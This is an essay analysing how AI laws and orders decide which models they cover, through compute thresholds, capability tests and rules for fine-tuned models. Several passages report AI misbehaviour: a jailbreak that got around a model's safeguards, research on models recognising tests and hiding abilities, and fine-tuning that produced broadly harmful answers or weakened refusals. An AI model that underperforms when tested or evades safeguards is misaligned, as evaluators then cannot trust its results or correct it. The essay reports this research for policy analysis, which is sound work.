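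In the same period, models also began to use far more compute to answer. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it replies. For a model with 400 billion parameters, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as much. The longer reply may solve a problem that the shorter one would get wrong. This compute doesn't count toward the training total unless the developer uses the replies to train a model, so how long a model reasons for its users doesn't affect whether it meets a training-compute trigger.

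A fixed compute threshold steadily weakens as training methods improve. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took the typical published training recipe and public text dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Over the period, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could achieve with about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP what would have taken 10^25 FLOP with 2019 methods.

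That last step is a long extrapolation, because their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a million times less than the EU threshold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. The true gain near the threshold could well be larger than small experiments suggest. This is also the best remaining argument for counting compute. If good methods help most at scale, the most capable models will keep coming from the largest runs, even while smaller ones improve.

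The newest evidence comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published perplexity measurements for 13 models on text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to these measurements. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If compute grew steadily and nothing else changed, the decline should gradually slow, because each further improvement takes a larger multiple of compute. So OpenAI changed either its methods or the pace at which it scaled up its runs.

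gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the second explanation needs no new speed of discovery. On this account OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of saved-up research and a backlog of computing power within months. That reading is plausible, and a compute trigger would register the part that came from larger runs. It would still miss the part that came from research. The data are also thin. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI had little held-out text to test on and that the figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The blog's author doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, however, and it would take a large error to produce a sevenfold change.

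Counting the models above each threshold would help show how selective the thresholds are, but leading developers rarely publish their training compute. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's note, reports only that a "significant number" of providers had passed 10^25 by July 2025. The number will probably keep growing, because 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, running at 40% utilisation, would reach 10^25 in three days and 10^26 in a month.

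A fixed threshold therefore produces two kinds of error over time. More and more models above it are no longer near the frontier, and models below it gain abilities that only the largest ones used to have. Which error matters more depends on the harm a law is meant to prevent. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its main problem is that the threshold covers a growing number of models that are behind the frontier. Executive Order 14110 was concerned with particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A model that gives such help does not become safer when other models overtake it, so the models below the threshold would have been the bigger worry.

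### Proposals to move or replace the lines

The AI Act allows the European Commission to change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act and to add benchmarks and other indicators so that the thresholds keep up with better algorithms and hardware. In its published questions and answers, the Commission goes further, saying it "must" adjust the threshold when necessary. In its guidelines, it also calls compute an imperfect proxy, and it may use benchmarks in future to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

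Raising the threshold to 10^26 would match the American one and exclude many models that are no longer among the most advanced. The presumption would also no longer cover the model trained on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or any similarly efficient model that turned out to be dangerous. The Commission could still designate such a model individually, so a higher threshold would need to come with more testing of models below it.

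Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants to replace training compute as the measure, at least for the limits that AI companies set for themselves. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a number that developers could compare and build shared safety standards on. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the plan, under which each company would commit not to cross a common limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

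A trigger based on perplexity would be a model trigger, or close to one, because it depends on how well the trained model predicts text and not on how much compute its training used. It would therefore reflect better data and algorithms, which a count of operations misses. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who finds perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

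The drawback is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response, but pointed out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train. The European total is the better measure on this point because it includes both stages.

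Perplexity would also be harder to write into a statute. Scores depend on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so a score on OpenAI's code is of little use for judging another company's model. Developers could compare their own models over time, which may be enough for voluntary limits. A legal limit would need a common test that no developer had trained on, kept by someone who doesn't sell models.

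## Triggers based on what the model can do

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, but governments mostly worry about specific things a model might do, such as breaking into a power company's network or helping someone make a pathogen. Executive Order 14110, the EU AI Act and Executive Order 14409 each have a trigger that refers directly to a model's abilities. These triggers differ enough that a model could meet any one of them without meeting the others.

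### The dual-use definition of 2023

The compute thresholds in President Biden's order were stand-ins for a definition that was mostly about danger. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a "dual-use foundation model" had to meet five conditions:

- its developer trained it on broad data;
- it generally used self-supervision, which means learning by predicting missing parts of the data, without people labelling the right answers;
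- it had at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it was applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it exhibited, "or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets; and evading human control through deception.

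The conditions on broad data and self-supervision concern the training process, and the parameter count concerns size. A model had to meet all five conditions, so failing any one of these three could exempt a dangerous model. A model trained only on DNA would probably have failed the definition even if it could design a pathogen, because its data are not broad and it is useful in few contexts. The order's interim threshold of 10^23 operations covered such models anyway, which was inconsistent with the definition.

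The words "could be easily modified" mean that testing the product as sold is not enough. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for malware, but anyone with a modest budget can undo that training in an afternoon, the ability to write malware still counts. The order also said that a model met the definition even if its developer gave it to users with safeguards against the dangerous abilities. But it didn't define "easily", which could depend on money, time or skill. A security firm can get more out of a model in a month than an amateur can in an evening. The compute thresholds determined who had to report, so nobody needed to settle what "easily" meant before Trump revoked the order.

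The events of June 2026 suggest that Biden's drafters were right to count a model's underlying abilities regardless of its safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 is a version of its Mythos 5 model with reduced abilities in hacking, biology and AI research, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models after a demonstration that users could get around Fable's safeguards with a jailbreak. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* (2026) points out that no systematic evaluation led to the controls. Another company found the jailbreak and alerted officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations. The 2023 definition would have counted the underlying ability from the start, without anyone needing to find a jailbreak.

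### High-impact capabilities and Annex XIII

The AI Act compares a model with its rivals. A general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Below the 10^25 FLOP line, where the act presumes nothing, the European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the act:

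- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or an estimate of it from the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how readily it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
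- its reach in the EU market, which the act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

Only the benchmarks, and to some extent the kinds of input and output, concern what the model can do. Parameters, data and compute indicate how much went into it, and the user numbers indicate how far it has spread. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is under the compute threshold, but if it matched the leading models at programming and had 15,000 European business users, the Commission could designate it based on its benchmark results and reach. The act does not weight the criteria or set a passing score, so the provider couldn't calculate the outcome beforehand.

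A relative standard keeps the group of covered models small. A standard fixed at its 2024 level would cover most serious models released this year, and the AI Office would have to spread its evaluators across all of them. But under a relative standard, models lose coverage when newer ones overtake them, even though they are no safer than before.

### Why the 2026 order has no compute number

The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model led to Executive Order 14409. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched those abilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, also attributes the administration's change of course to evidence of models circumventing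 their guardrails and to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use.

In May, Trump nearly signed a stricter order with a ninety-day review, but he pulled it because he feared it would hurt American companies competing with China. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits former White House AI czar David Sacks with securing the thirty-day limit and the voluntary terms. Sacks also secured agreement that the order should apply only to advanced models.

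The White House has not explained why it left compute out. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, only contrasts the order with the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach". The most likely reason is that the alarm was about one ability, and a compute threshold is a poor way to identify models that have it. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would cover large models that are not especially good at hacking and miss a smaller one trained intensively on security work. Politics probably mattered too, since Trump had campaigned on repealing the order that contained the compute thresholds.

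The trigger may still depend on compute. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser whose reaction appears in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, suspected that the secrecy might hide a failure to agree on a better threshold than 10^26 FLOP. That is a guess, and a compute threshold would fit badly with an order that tells agencies to assess "advanced cyber capabilities".

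Those words also make the trigger narrow. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not meet it. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a set of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Theo Bearman argues that the designation should also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the ability to automate AI research. It is much less clear that an agency like the NSA, which is well equipped to judge hacking, could judge biology as well.

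### What became of the August framework

The order gave agencies sixty days, until August 1, to build the classified benchmark, set the threshold and design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The article also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 officials went through the framework with staff from those three companies and others, including Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

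Everything known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the thirty-day review, the developer limits its own employees' access to the model, keeps it in a high-security environment and logs who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

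This definition differs from the one the order led people to expect. "State-of-the-art" is a relative standard, like the EU's, and the order doesn't mention it. "Closed-source" depends on whether the developer will publish the weights, not on capability. Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so a test before release matters more for open models than for a model the developer can switch off. Ferren and Nguyen also note in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that researchers have reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws with open-weight systems. The exclusion may have a practical explanation, since few American companies at the frontier publish their best models and the government cannot expect Chinese companies to volunteer.

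The public does not know whether the NSA has set a threshold. The official's August 3 statement was about the framework, and the classified benchmark is a separate task under the same section of the order. When Conner wrote in mid-October, the public also did not know which models the framework covered.

Almost as little is known about who is taking part. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to the leading developers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that he did not name the companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model, and that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the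 White House in September to publish the framework, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

The government restricted models this summer without using the new trigger. The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came from export law. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in early July the administration approved a broad launch. Both happened before the framework was due. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that after the action against Anthropic no developer could treat such a request as optional. That seems right, and it makes the missing threshold more serious, because companies face consequences for exceeding a limit they haven't been told.

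| | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | AI Act | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities that count | Weapons, hacking, evading control | General ability | Hacking; the framework reportedly adds national security risk more broadly |
| Standard | "High levels of performance", undefined | The most advanced models at the time | Classified; reportedly "state-of-the-art" |
| Who applies it | Developers, using compute numbers in the interim | Provider above 10^25 FLOP; Commission below | Director of the NSA |
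| Effect of safeguards | None | None | Unknown |
| Consequence | Mandatory reports | Mandatory duties | Voluntary access for up to thirty days |

None of these triggers comes near the bank's scorecards or the benefit rules, which can do only one thing.

### Testing a model that is still changing

A capability test requires an existing model, and the order's framework applies late, shortly before release to outsiders. By then the company's own staff may have used the model for some time. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public models.

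A model's abilities keep changing until its developer stops training it, so a test halfway through would be out of date by release. Testing a nearly finished model gives officials a more accurate result but less time to act on it.

Developers can partly solve this problem by testing unfinished models and setting the warning threshold below the level they consider dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, since rewritten, required tests at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also counts improvements in method. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that a model would reach the threshold with one-sixth of the effective compute needed to become dangerous. A model that narrowly passed one test could therefore gain a fourfold increase in effective compute before the next and still need 1.5 times as much to reach the dangerous level.

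That margin is enough only if nobody finds a better way to use the model in the meantime. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques that people apply to a finished model, such as better prompts, access to tools, and software that lets it work through a task in steps. Most of them raised benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Careful testers will already have used the techniques they know about, so only new ones use up the margin, but a single good one could use up all of it.

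A capability trigger that has to apply before a model is finished depends on a prediction of what the model will be able to do, and that prediction will usually be based on compute. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends combining compute and capability triggers, with compute as an initial filter that prompts closer scrutiny.

### What a failed attempt proves

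A test in which a model succeeds shows that it has the ability. A test in which it fails shows much less. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network on 1% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − 0.99^n

If a model succeeds at a task in about 1% of attempts, testers who try 50 times have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and may then conclude that the model can't do the task. A criminal group that tries 500 times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Each attempt would cost the testers and the criminals the same amount, but the criminals expect to make money, so they have more reason to keep trying.

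A model's capabilities also depend on the system around it. Nguyen argues that frontier systems have no fixed ceiling on their capabilities, and that a model which looks unremarkable on its own could become a potent hacking tool inside an automated pipeline. Nguyen would have the government designate whole systems, including their data pipelines and the way companies deploy them. This would measure danger more accurately but be much harder to apply, since one model can be part of thousands of systems, most of which don't exist when it is released.

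Time limits widen the gap between testers and attackers. Bearman notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach conclusions in the time AI companies gave them. Under the order, the government can expect thirty days at most, and the testers share that time with officials who want to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own networks.

Allowing for all this means setting the legal threshold well below the dangerous level, as Anthropic did with its buffer. But a lower threshold also covers more harmless models. Nguyen likewise argues that a definition that covers too much uses up the few people able to do the work.

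### Models that recognise a test

Testers normally assume that a model is trying to do well, but that assumption is weaker if the model can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest models, reached an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. The human baseline was 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents doing tasks than on ordinary chats, which is a problem for tests of hacking because they mostly involve agents.

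The study measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they underperform on it. Models improve quickly, so these figures are more likely to understate than overstate what current models can do.

Testers can partly address the problem of hidden abilities by training the model on the task instead of only asking it to do the task. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to restore the ability fully. A model that learned to hide an ability on its own, without researchers training it to, might be harder to unlock.

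Whether the US government could use this method depends on the kind of access it gets. Somebody who can only send questions to a company's server can't retrain the model. Defense One notes that "access" might mean using a service that the company controls, running a copy inside a government environment, or receiving the model to test the security of classified networks. The reported terms of the framework don't specify which kind.

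### A threshold the developer cannot see

A developer can calculate the compute used to train its model, but it can't compare the model with a secret threshold. The White House fact sheet describes the benchmark as one "against which industry may assess their models", but in practice a developer would have to ask the government, as the order allows. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. Ball objects, more basically, that most staff at the AI companies don't have the security clearances to read the rules that apply to their own work.

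There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. If they were published, adversaries could learn which weaknesses the NSA considers important, and developers could train on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, which would spoil them as a test. These reasons don't apply to the standard itself, so the NSA could publish that, for example that a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, and keep the actual networks classified. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that nearly everything else in the framework is secret as well, including which companies are covered and which "trusted partners" get early access.

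Secrecy is also harder to accept when one agency both designs the test and judges the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director does both, and nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and staff with relevant experience, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on the developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Independent assessment would add time to a review that can last at most thirty days.

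An independent assessor would make designations more accurate and give developers some reason to trust them, but it would not help companies plan. A company deciding in January whether to start a training run needs to know whether the model will be covered in June, and under a classified standard it can find out only by building the model and submitting it.

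## Fine-tuned, distilled and otherwise modified models

Most companies that build on AI modify a model that somebody else trained, as the recruitment firm did to make its screener. Regulators have to decide whether the modified version is a new model and who is responsible for it. The original developer's test results may no longer hold for the modified version, and the firm did very little training compared with the developer.

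### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act's recitals accept that a company can fine-tune an existing general-purpose model into a new one, but the act does not specify when that company becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a test, which works in four steps:

1. If the original provider trains its own model further, or pays somebody else to do it, the result is still the same model, even after release. As Orrick points out, the remaining steps apply only to other companies, known as downstream modifiers.
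2. A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.
3. The Commission treats a change as significant, as a rule of thumb, if it took more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model.
4. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the line is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

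The recruitment firm is nowhere near the line. Suppose the original developer used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model with 70 billion parameters, and the firm tunes it on 100 million tokens of old job applications. A third of the original compute is about 1.7 × 10^25. The Commission's formula for dense models gives the compute for the tuning:

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 1/400,000 of the threshold. At the chip price and utilisation assumed earlier, the tuning costs about $60. A modification large enough to reach the threshold would cost about $23 million and require the firm to train on some 40 trillion tokens.

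Under the fourth step, the line for the same model could fall to about 3.3 × 10^24, five times lower, if the developer had kept its compute figure secret. The difference is greater for a model just under the threshold for systemic risk. If the model was trained with 9 × 10^24, the line is a third of that, 3 × 10^24, but a modifier with no way of estimating the original figure would have to use 3.3 × 10^22, which is ninety times lower. A company that modifies a model could therefore become a provider because the original developer published too little about its compute.

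The Commission first proposed a fixed threshold of around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of its draft threshold for general-purpose models, according to *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a note by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. A fixed threshold treats the same fine-tuning differently depending on the size of the model. Tuning on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP for a model with a billion parameters and 2.4 × 10^21 for one with 400 billion. The relative threshold removes that difference, which is why the Commission adopted it.

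A modifier that crosses the threshold needs to document only its change, and its copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess the risks and protect the model. Those extra duties are hard to limit to the modification, because testing a change for dangerous abilities requires testing the modified model.

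The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the criterion today and describes it as forward-looking. Its documents are inconsistent about whether the one-third threshold is decisive. In the guidelines, one third is an indication and the real test is whether the change is significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with using more than one third. A company that made a dangerous change with little compute would be a provider under the guidelines' wording but probably not under the FAQ's.

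### Changes that nobody has to answer for

The rule depends heavily on who does the training. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If it then adds another 2 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25 and it must notify the Commission. If a different company downloads the model and does the same additional training, it uses 22% of the original compute. That is less than a third, so the company is not a provider by the indicative criterion. The original provider did not do the additional training, so probably nobody would have to notify the Commission about the company's model, even though it could be identical to the provider's.

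Merging produces a similar gap. Engineers can sometimes combine two models with the same structure by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computation. When the Commission estimates the compute behind a merged model, it adds up the compute of both originals, so merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. But a downstream company that merges them uses almost no compute, so it doesn't count as the provider of the merged model under the one-third criterion.

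Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) identifies two more problems with the guidelines. They don't specify whether successive changes add up, so a company that makes three changes of 15% each may or may not have crossed the line. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. The guidelines also don't settle who must update a model's documentation after a change below the line. Orrick thinks they imply that the original provider must, even though it did not make the change, unless the modifier releases the model under its own name.

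That answer works badly for open models. The AI Act does not oblige modifiers to tell the original provider what they have done, so Orrick recommends contracts with reporting duties, audit rights and compensation for fines. The recruitment firm simply downloaded its model, and the developer may never have heard of the firm. A developer that imposes a strict licence could also lose the act's exemptions for open-source models. Those exemptions require that anyone be free to modify the model, though the Commission allows reasonable safety restrictions.

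It can even be hard to tell who modified a model. Some developers let customers tune a model through an online service, where the customer supplies examples and the developer's computers adjust the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and it suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If so, the developer would often count as the modifier, and the tuned version would remain part of the developer's original model.

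### A change of purpose under Article 25

The recruitment firm still has duties under the AI Act because of what its screener does. Annex III lists systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the screener is high-risk. From December 2, 2027, its provider must manage risks, check data quality, keep documentation and provide for human oversight.

Under Article 25 of the act, a company becomes the provider of somebody else's high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it and it stays high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes so. The last condition explicitly covers general-purpose AI systems and has no compute threshold.

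The recruitment firm downloaded a model, not a system. It built the system itself by adding software that reads applications and shows employers a ranking, and it sells the result. That makes it a provider under the act's ordinary definition, so Article 25 is hardly needed to classify it as one. The article matters more for an employer that buys a general chatbot and instructs it to rank applicants. The employer hasn't changed the model's parameters, but it has arguably changed the system's purpose and could have all of a provider's obligations.

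The chatbot's supplier would then stop being the provider of that system. It would still have to cooperate and hand over information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk one. The recruitment firm should also get help from its model's developer. Open-source developers are usually exempt from giving documentation to companies that build on their models, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have systemic risk.

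### Colorado's two tests for a modification

Neither of Colorado's acts sets a compute threshold for modifications. The Colorado General Assembly's 2024 act defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that created "any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination". Anyone who made such a change became a developer with a duty of reasonable care, and a deployer had to complete a new impact assessment within ninety days after the modified system became available.

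That test looked at the likely effect of a change, so a $60 tuning run could meet it. If the hiring decisions attached to the recruitment firm's old applications favoured men, a model trained to imitate them would carry a foreseeable risk that the general model did not have when nobody was using it to rank people. The test's weakness is that a firm may honestly foresee no risk if it doesn't look for bias. The act also exempted systems that kept learning after release, as long as the deployer or its contractor had determined the changes in advance in its first impact assessment and the technical documentation included them.

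The Colorado General Assembly's 2026 act defines a modification as a deliberate change that materially alters the system's "intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted use", which is close to Article 25. Contracts and marketing material will usually show whether this has happened, without any analysis of outputs. If an unaffiliated company has changed the use in this way, an earlier developer is not responsible as a developer, which protects whoever published the recruitment firm's base model.

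The 2026 act has separate rules for changes that don't alter a system's use. A "material update" is a new version, including a change to "model parameters", that the developer knows or should know is likely to affect the system's outputs or performance in a way relevant to its intended use. Routine maintenance and bug fixes don't count unless they materially influence outputs or performance in that use. The developer must notify deployers of a material update within a reasonable time, and can do so through public release notes if it tells each deployer about them. It must also keep change logs and version numbers for three years.

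| Change | EU one-third rule | EU high-risk rules | Colorado 2024 act | Colorado 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment firm tunes a general model to rank applicants | Not a new provider | Provider of a high-risk system | Modification if it creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination | Modification, because the use changes |
| The firm retrains the screener on newer applications | Not a new provider | Already the provider; new assessment if the change is substantial | Same test, applied again | No modification; notice to employers if results are likely to change materially |
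| An employer instructs a general chatbot to rank applicants | No training, so not a new provider | Probably provider of a high-risk system | Same test, if an instruction counts as a change to the system | Probably a modification of the configured use |

Colorado's tests treat retraining differently. A screener that learns from a biased new batch of job applications can become less fair while its purpose stays the same. Under the 2024 act, that could have led to another discrimination assessment. Under the 2026 act, employers get a notice, but nobody has to test the new version for bias.

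### California's cumulative count

California applies a compute threshold to modified models, but lawyers disagree about whom it covers. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count "shall include computing for the original training run and for any subsequent fine-tuning", as well as reinforcement learning and other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

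Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, interprets this as probably requiring a company that tunes another developer's model to count the original developer's compute as its own. His example is Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. If one of those models exceeded the compute threshold and Airbnb tuned it for customer service, Airbnb might technically be a frontier developer. Alibaba did not disclose the compute used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor the state could easily find out whether the model exceeded the threshold.

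*More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control written while the bill was pending, argues for the opposite reading. It cites the definition of a frontier developer, which covers a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" that much compute to do so. Companies that only tune other people's models would then have no duties under the bill. One reader objected in a comment that the bill's rule for adding up compute seems to include the original training run.

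The narrower reading fits the text better. The recruitment firm used 4.2 × 10^19 operations, and in the ordinary sense of "has used", it did not use the further 10^26 that another company ran on its own chips. The rule on cumulative counting still has a purpose if it applies only to a developer's own work. A company that spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has made a frontier model, though neither stage was large enough alone. Under the broader reading, a student who tuned a frontier model on one rented chip would count as a frontier developer.

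If a court took the broader reading anyway, a small company would escape the heaviest duties, because those apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. It would still have to publish a short transparency report when it released the model, report critical safety incidents and follow the act's whistleblower protections. These duties wouldn't ruin the company, but very few companies that tune a model would expect them.

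The narrower reading also leaves a gap. A company could take an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and add 2 × 10^25 of its own. The total would exceed 10^26, but no single developer would have used that much. Curl worries that well-known application companies such as Cursor and Harvey could offer near-frontier abilities by tuning open models. Out of Control predicts that most large companies will customise licensed models to save money, and that California will eventually try to regulate them too.

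Curl's compromise would count all the compute behind a model but cover only companies with a substantial business in developing AI. This would include Google and exclude Airbnb, but a company like Cursor might be hard to place. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, offered a cleaner solution by setting a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A company modifying a model would have had to count only the compute it used itself. Governor Newsom vetoed that broader bill after the 2024 session, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

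California may revisit the question soon, because its Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists what the department must consider, including whether people can tell that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. Both are difficult when the compute count includes another developer's unpublished training run.

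The original developer also faces some uncertainty. It must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the act doesn't define "substantially". A large developer must describe in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to report. Out of Control warned that the reporting duty could make developers responsible for changes by strangers, and said the bill should rule that out. The enacted duty applies when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, so a stranger's change probably does not trigger it.

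### Small changes with large effects

Under the one-third rule, the Commission imposes safety duties on large modifications of systemic-risk models because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how they change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee and deal with the effects of smaller modifications, but research on fine-tuning since 2025 gives good reason to doubt this.

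Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models that developers had trained to be helpful and harmless. Each of the 6,000 training examples paired a request for code with an answer that contained undisclosed security flaws. The researchers then asked the tuned models ordinary questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, the tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, and the original never did. On a broader set, the tuned model's rate was about 6%. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the harmful behaviour appeared well outside the subject of the training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes and builds on this experiment.

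The control experiments matter most for regulators. Tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did tuning on the insecure code when the requests explained that it was for teaching. The broadly harmful model and the teaching model were tuned with nearly the same data and compute, so a count of operations would not distinguish them.

The amount of training was also very small. If each example ran to about 500 tokens, tuning a model with 32 billion parameters would take about 6 × 10^17 FLOP. That is about a seventieth of the computation used in the recruitment firm's tuning, and less than a dollar's worth of chip time. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They used other narrow subjects, such as bad medical advice, and up to 40% of answers were misaligned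 in some of their models.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's built-in safeguards, such as its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that this can happen even when the person doing the tuning does not intend it. An original provider that tested its model carefully before release therefore cannot assume that the test results hold for a version somebody else has tuned.

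These experiments do not show that the recruitment firm's screener will turn hostile. Betley and colleagues chose data with a harmful pattern. Job applications are different, though a biased set could teach another kind of harmful pattern. Most fine-tuning is presumably harmless. If the EU lowered its threshold enough to cover a $1 modification, a huge number of small companies, researchers and hobbyists would become providers, and most of the resulting paperwork would describe unimportant changes.

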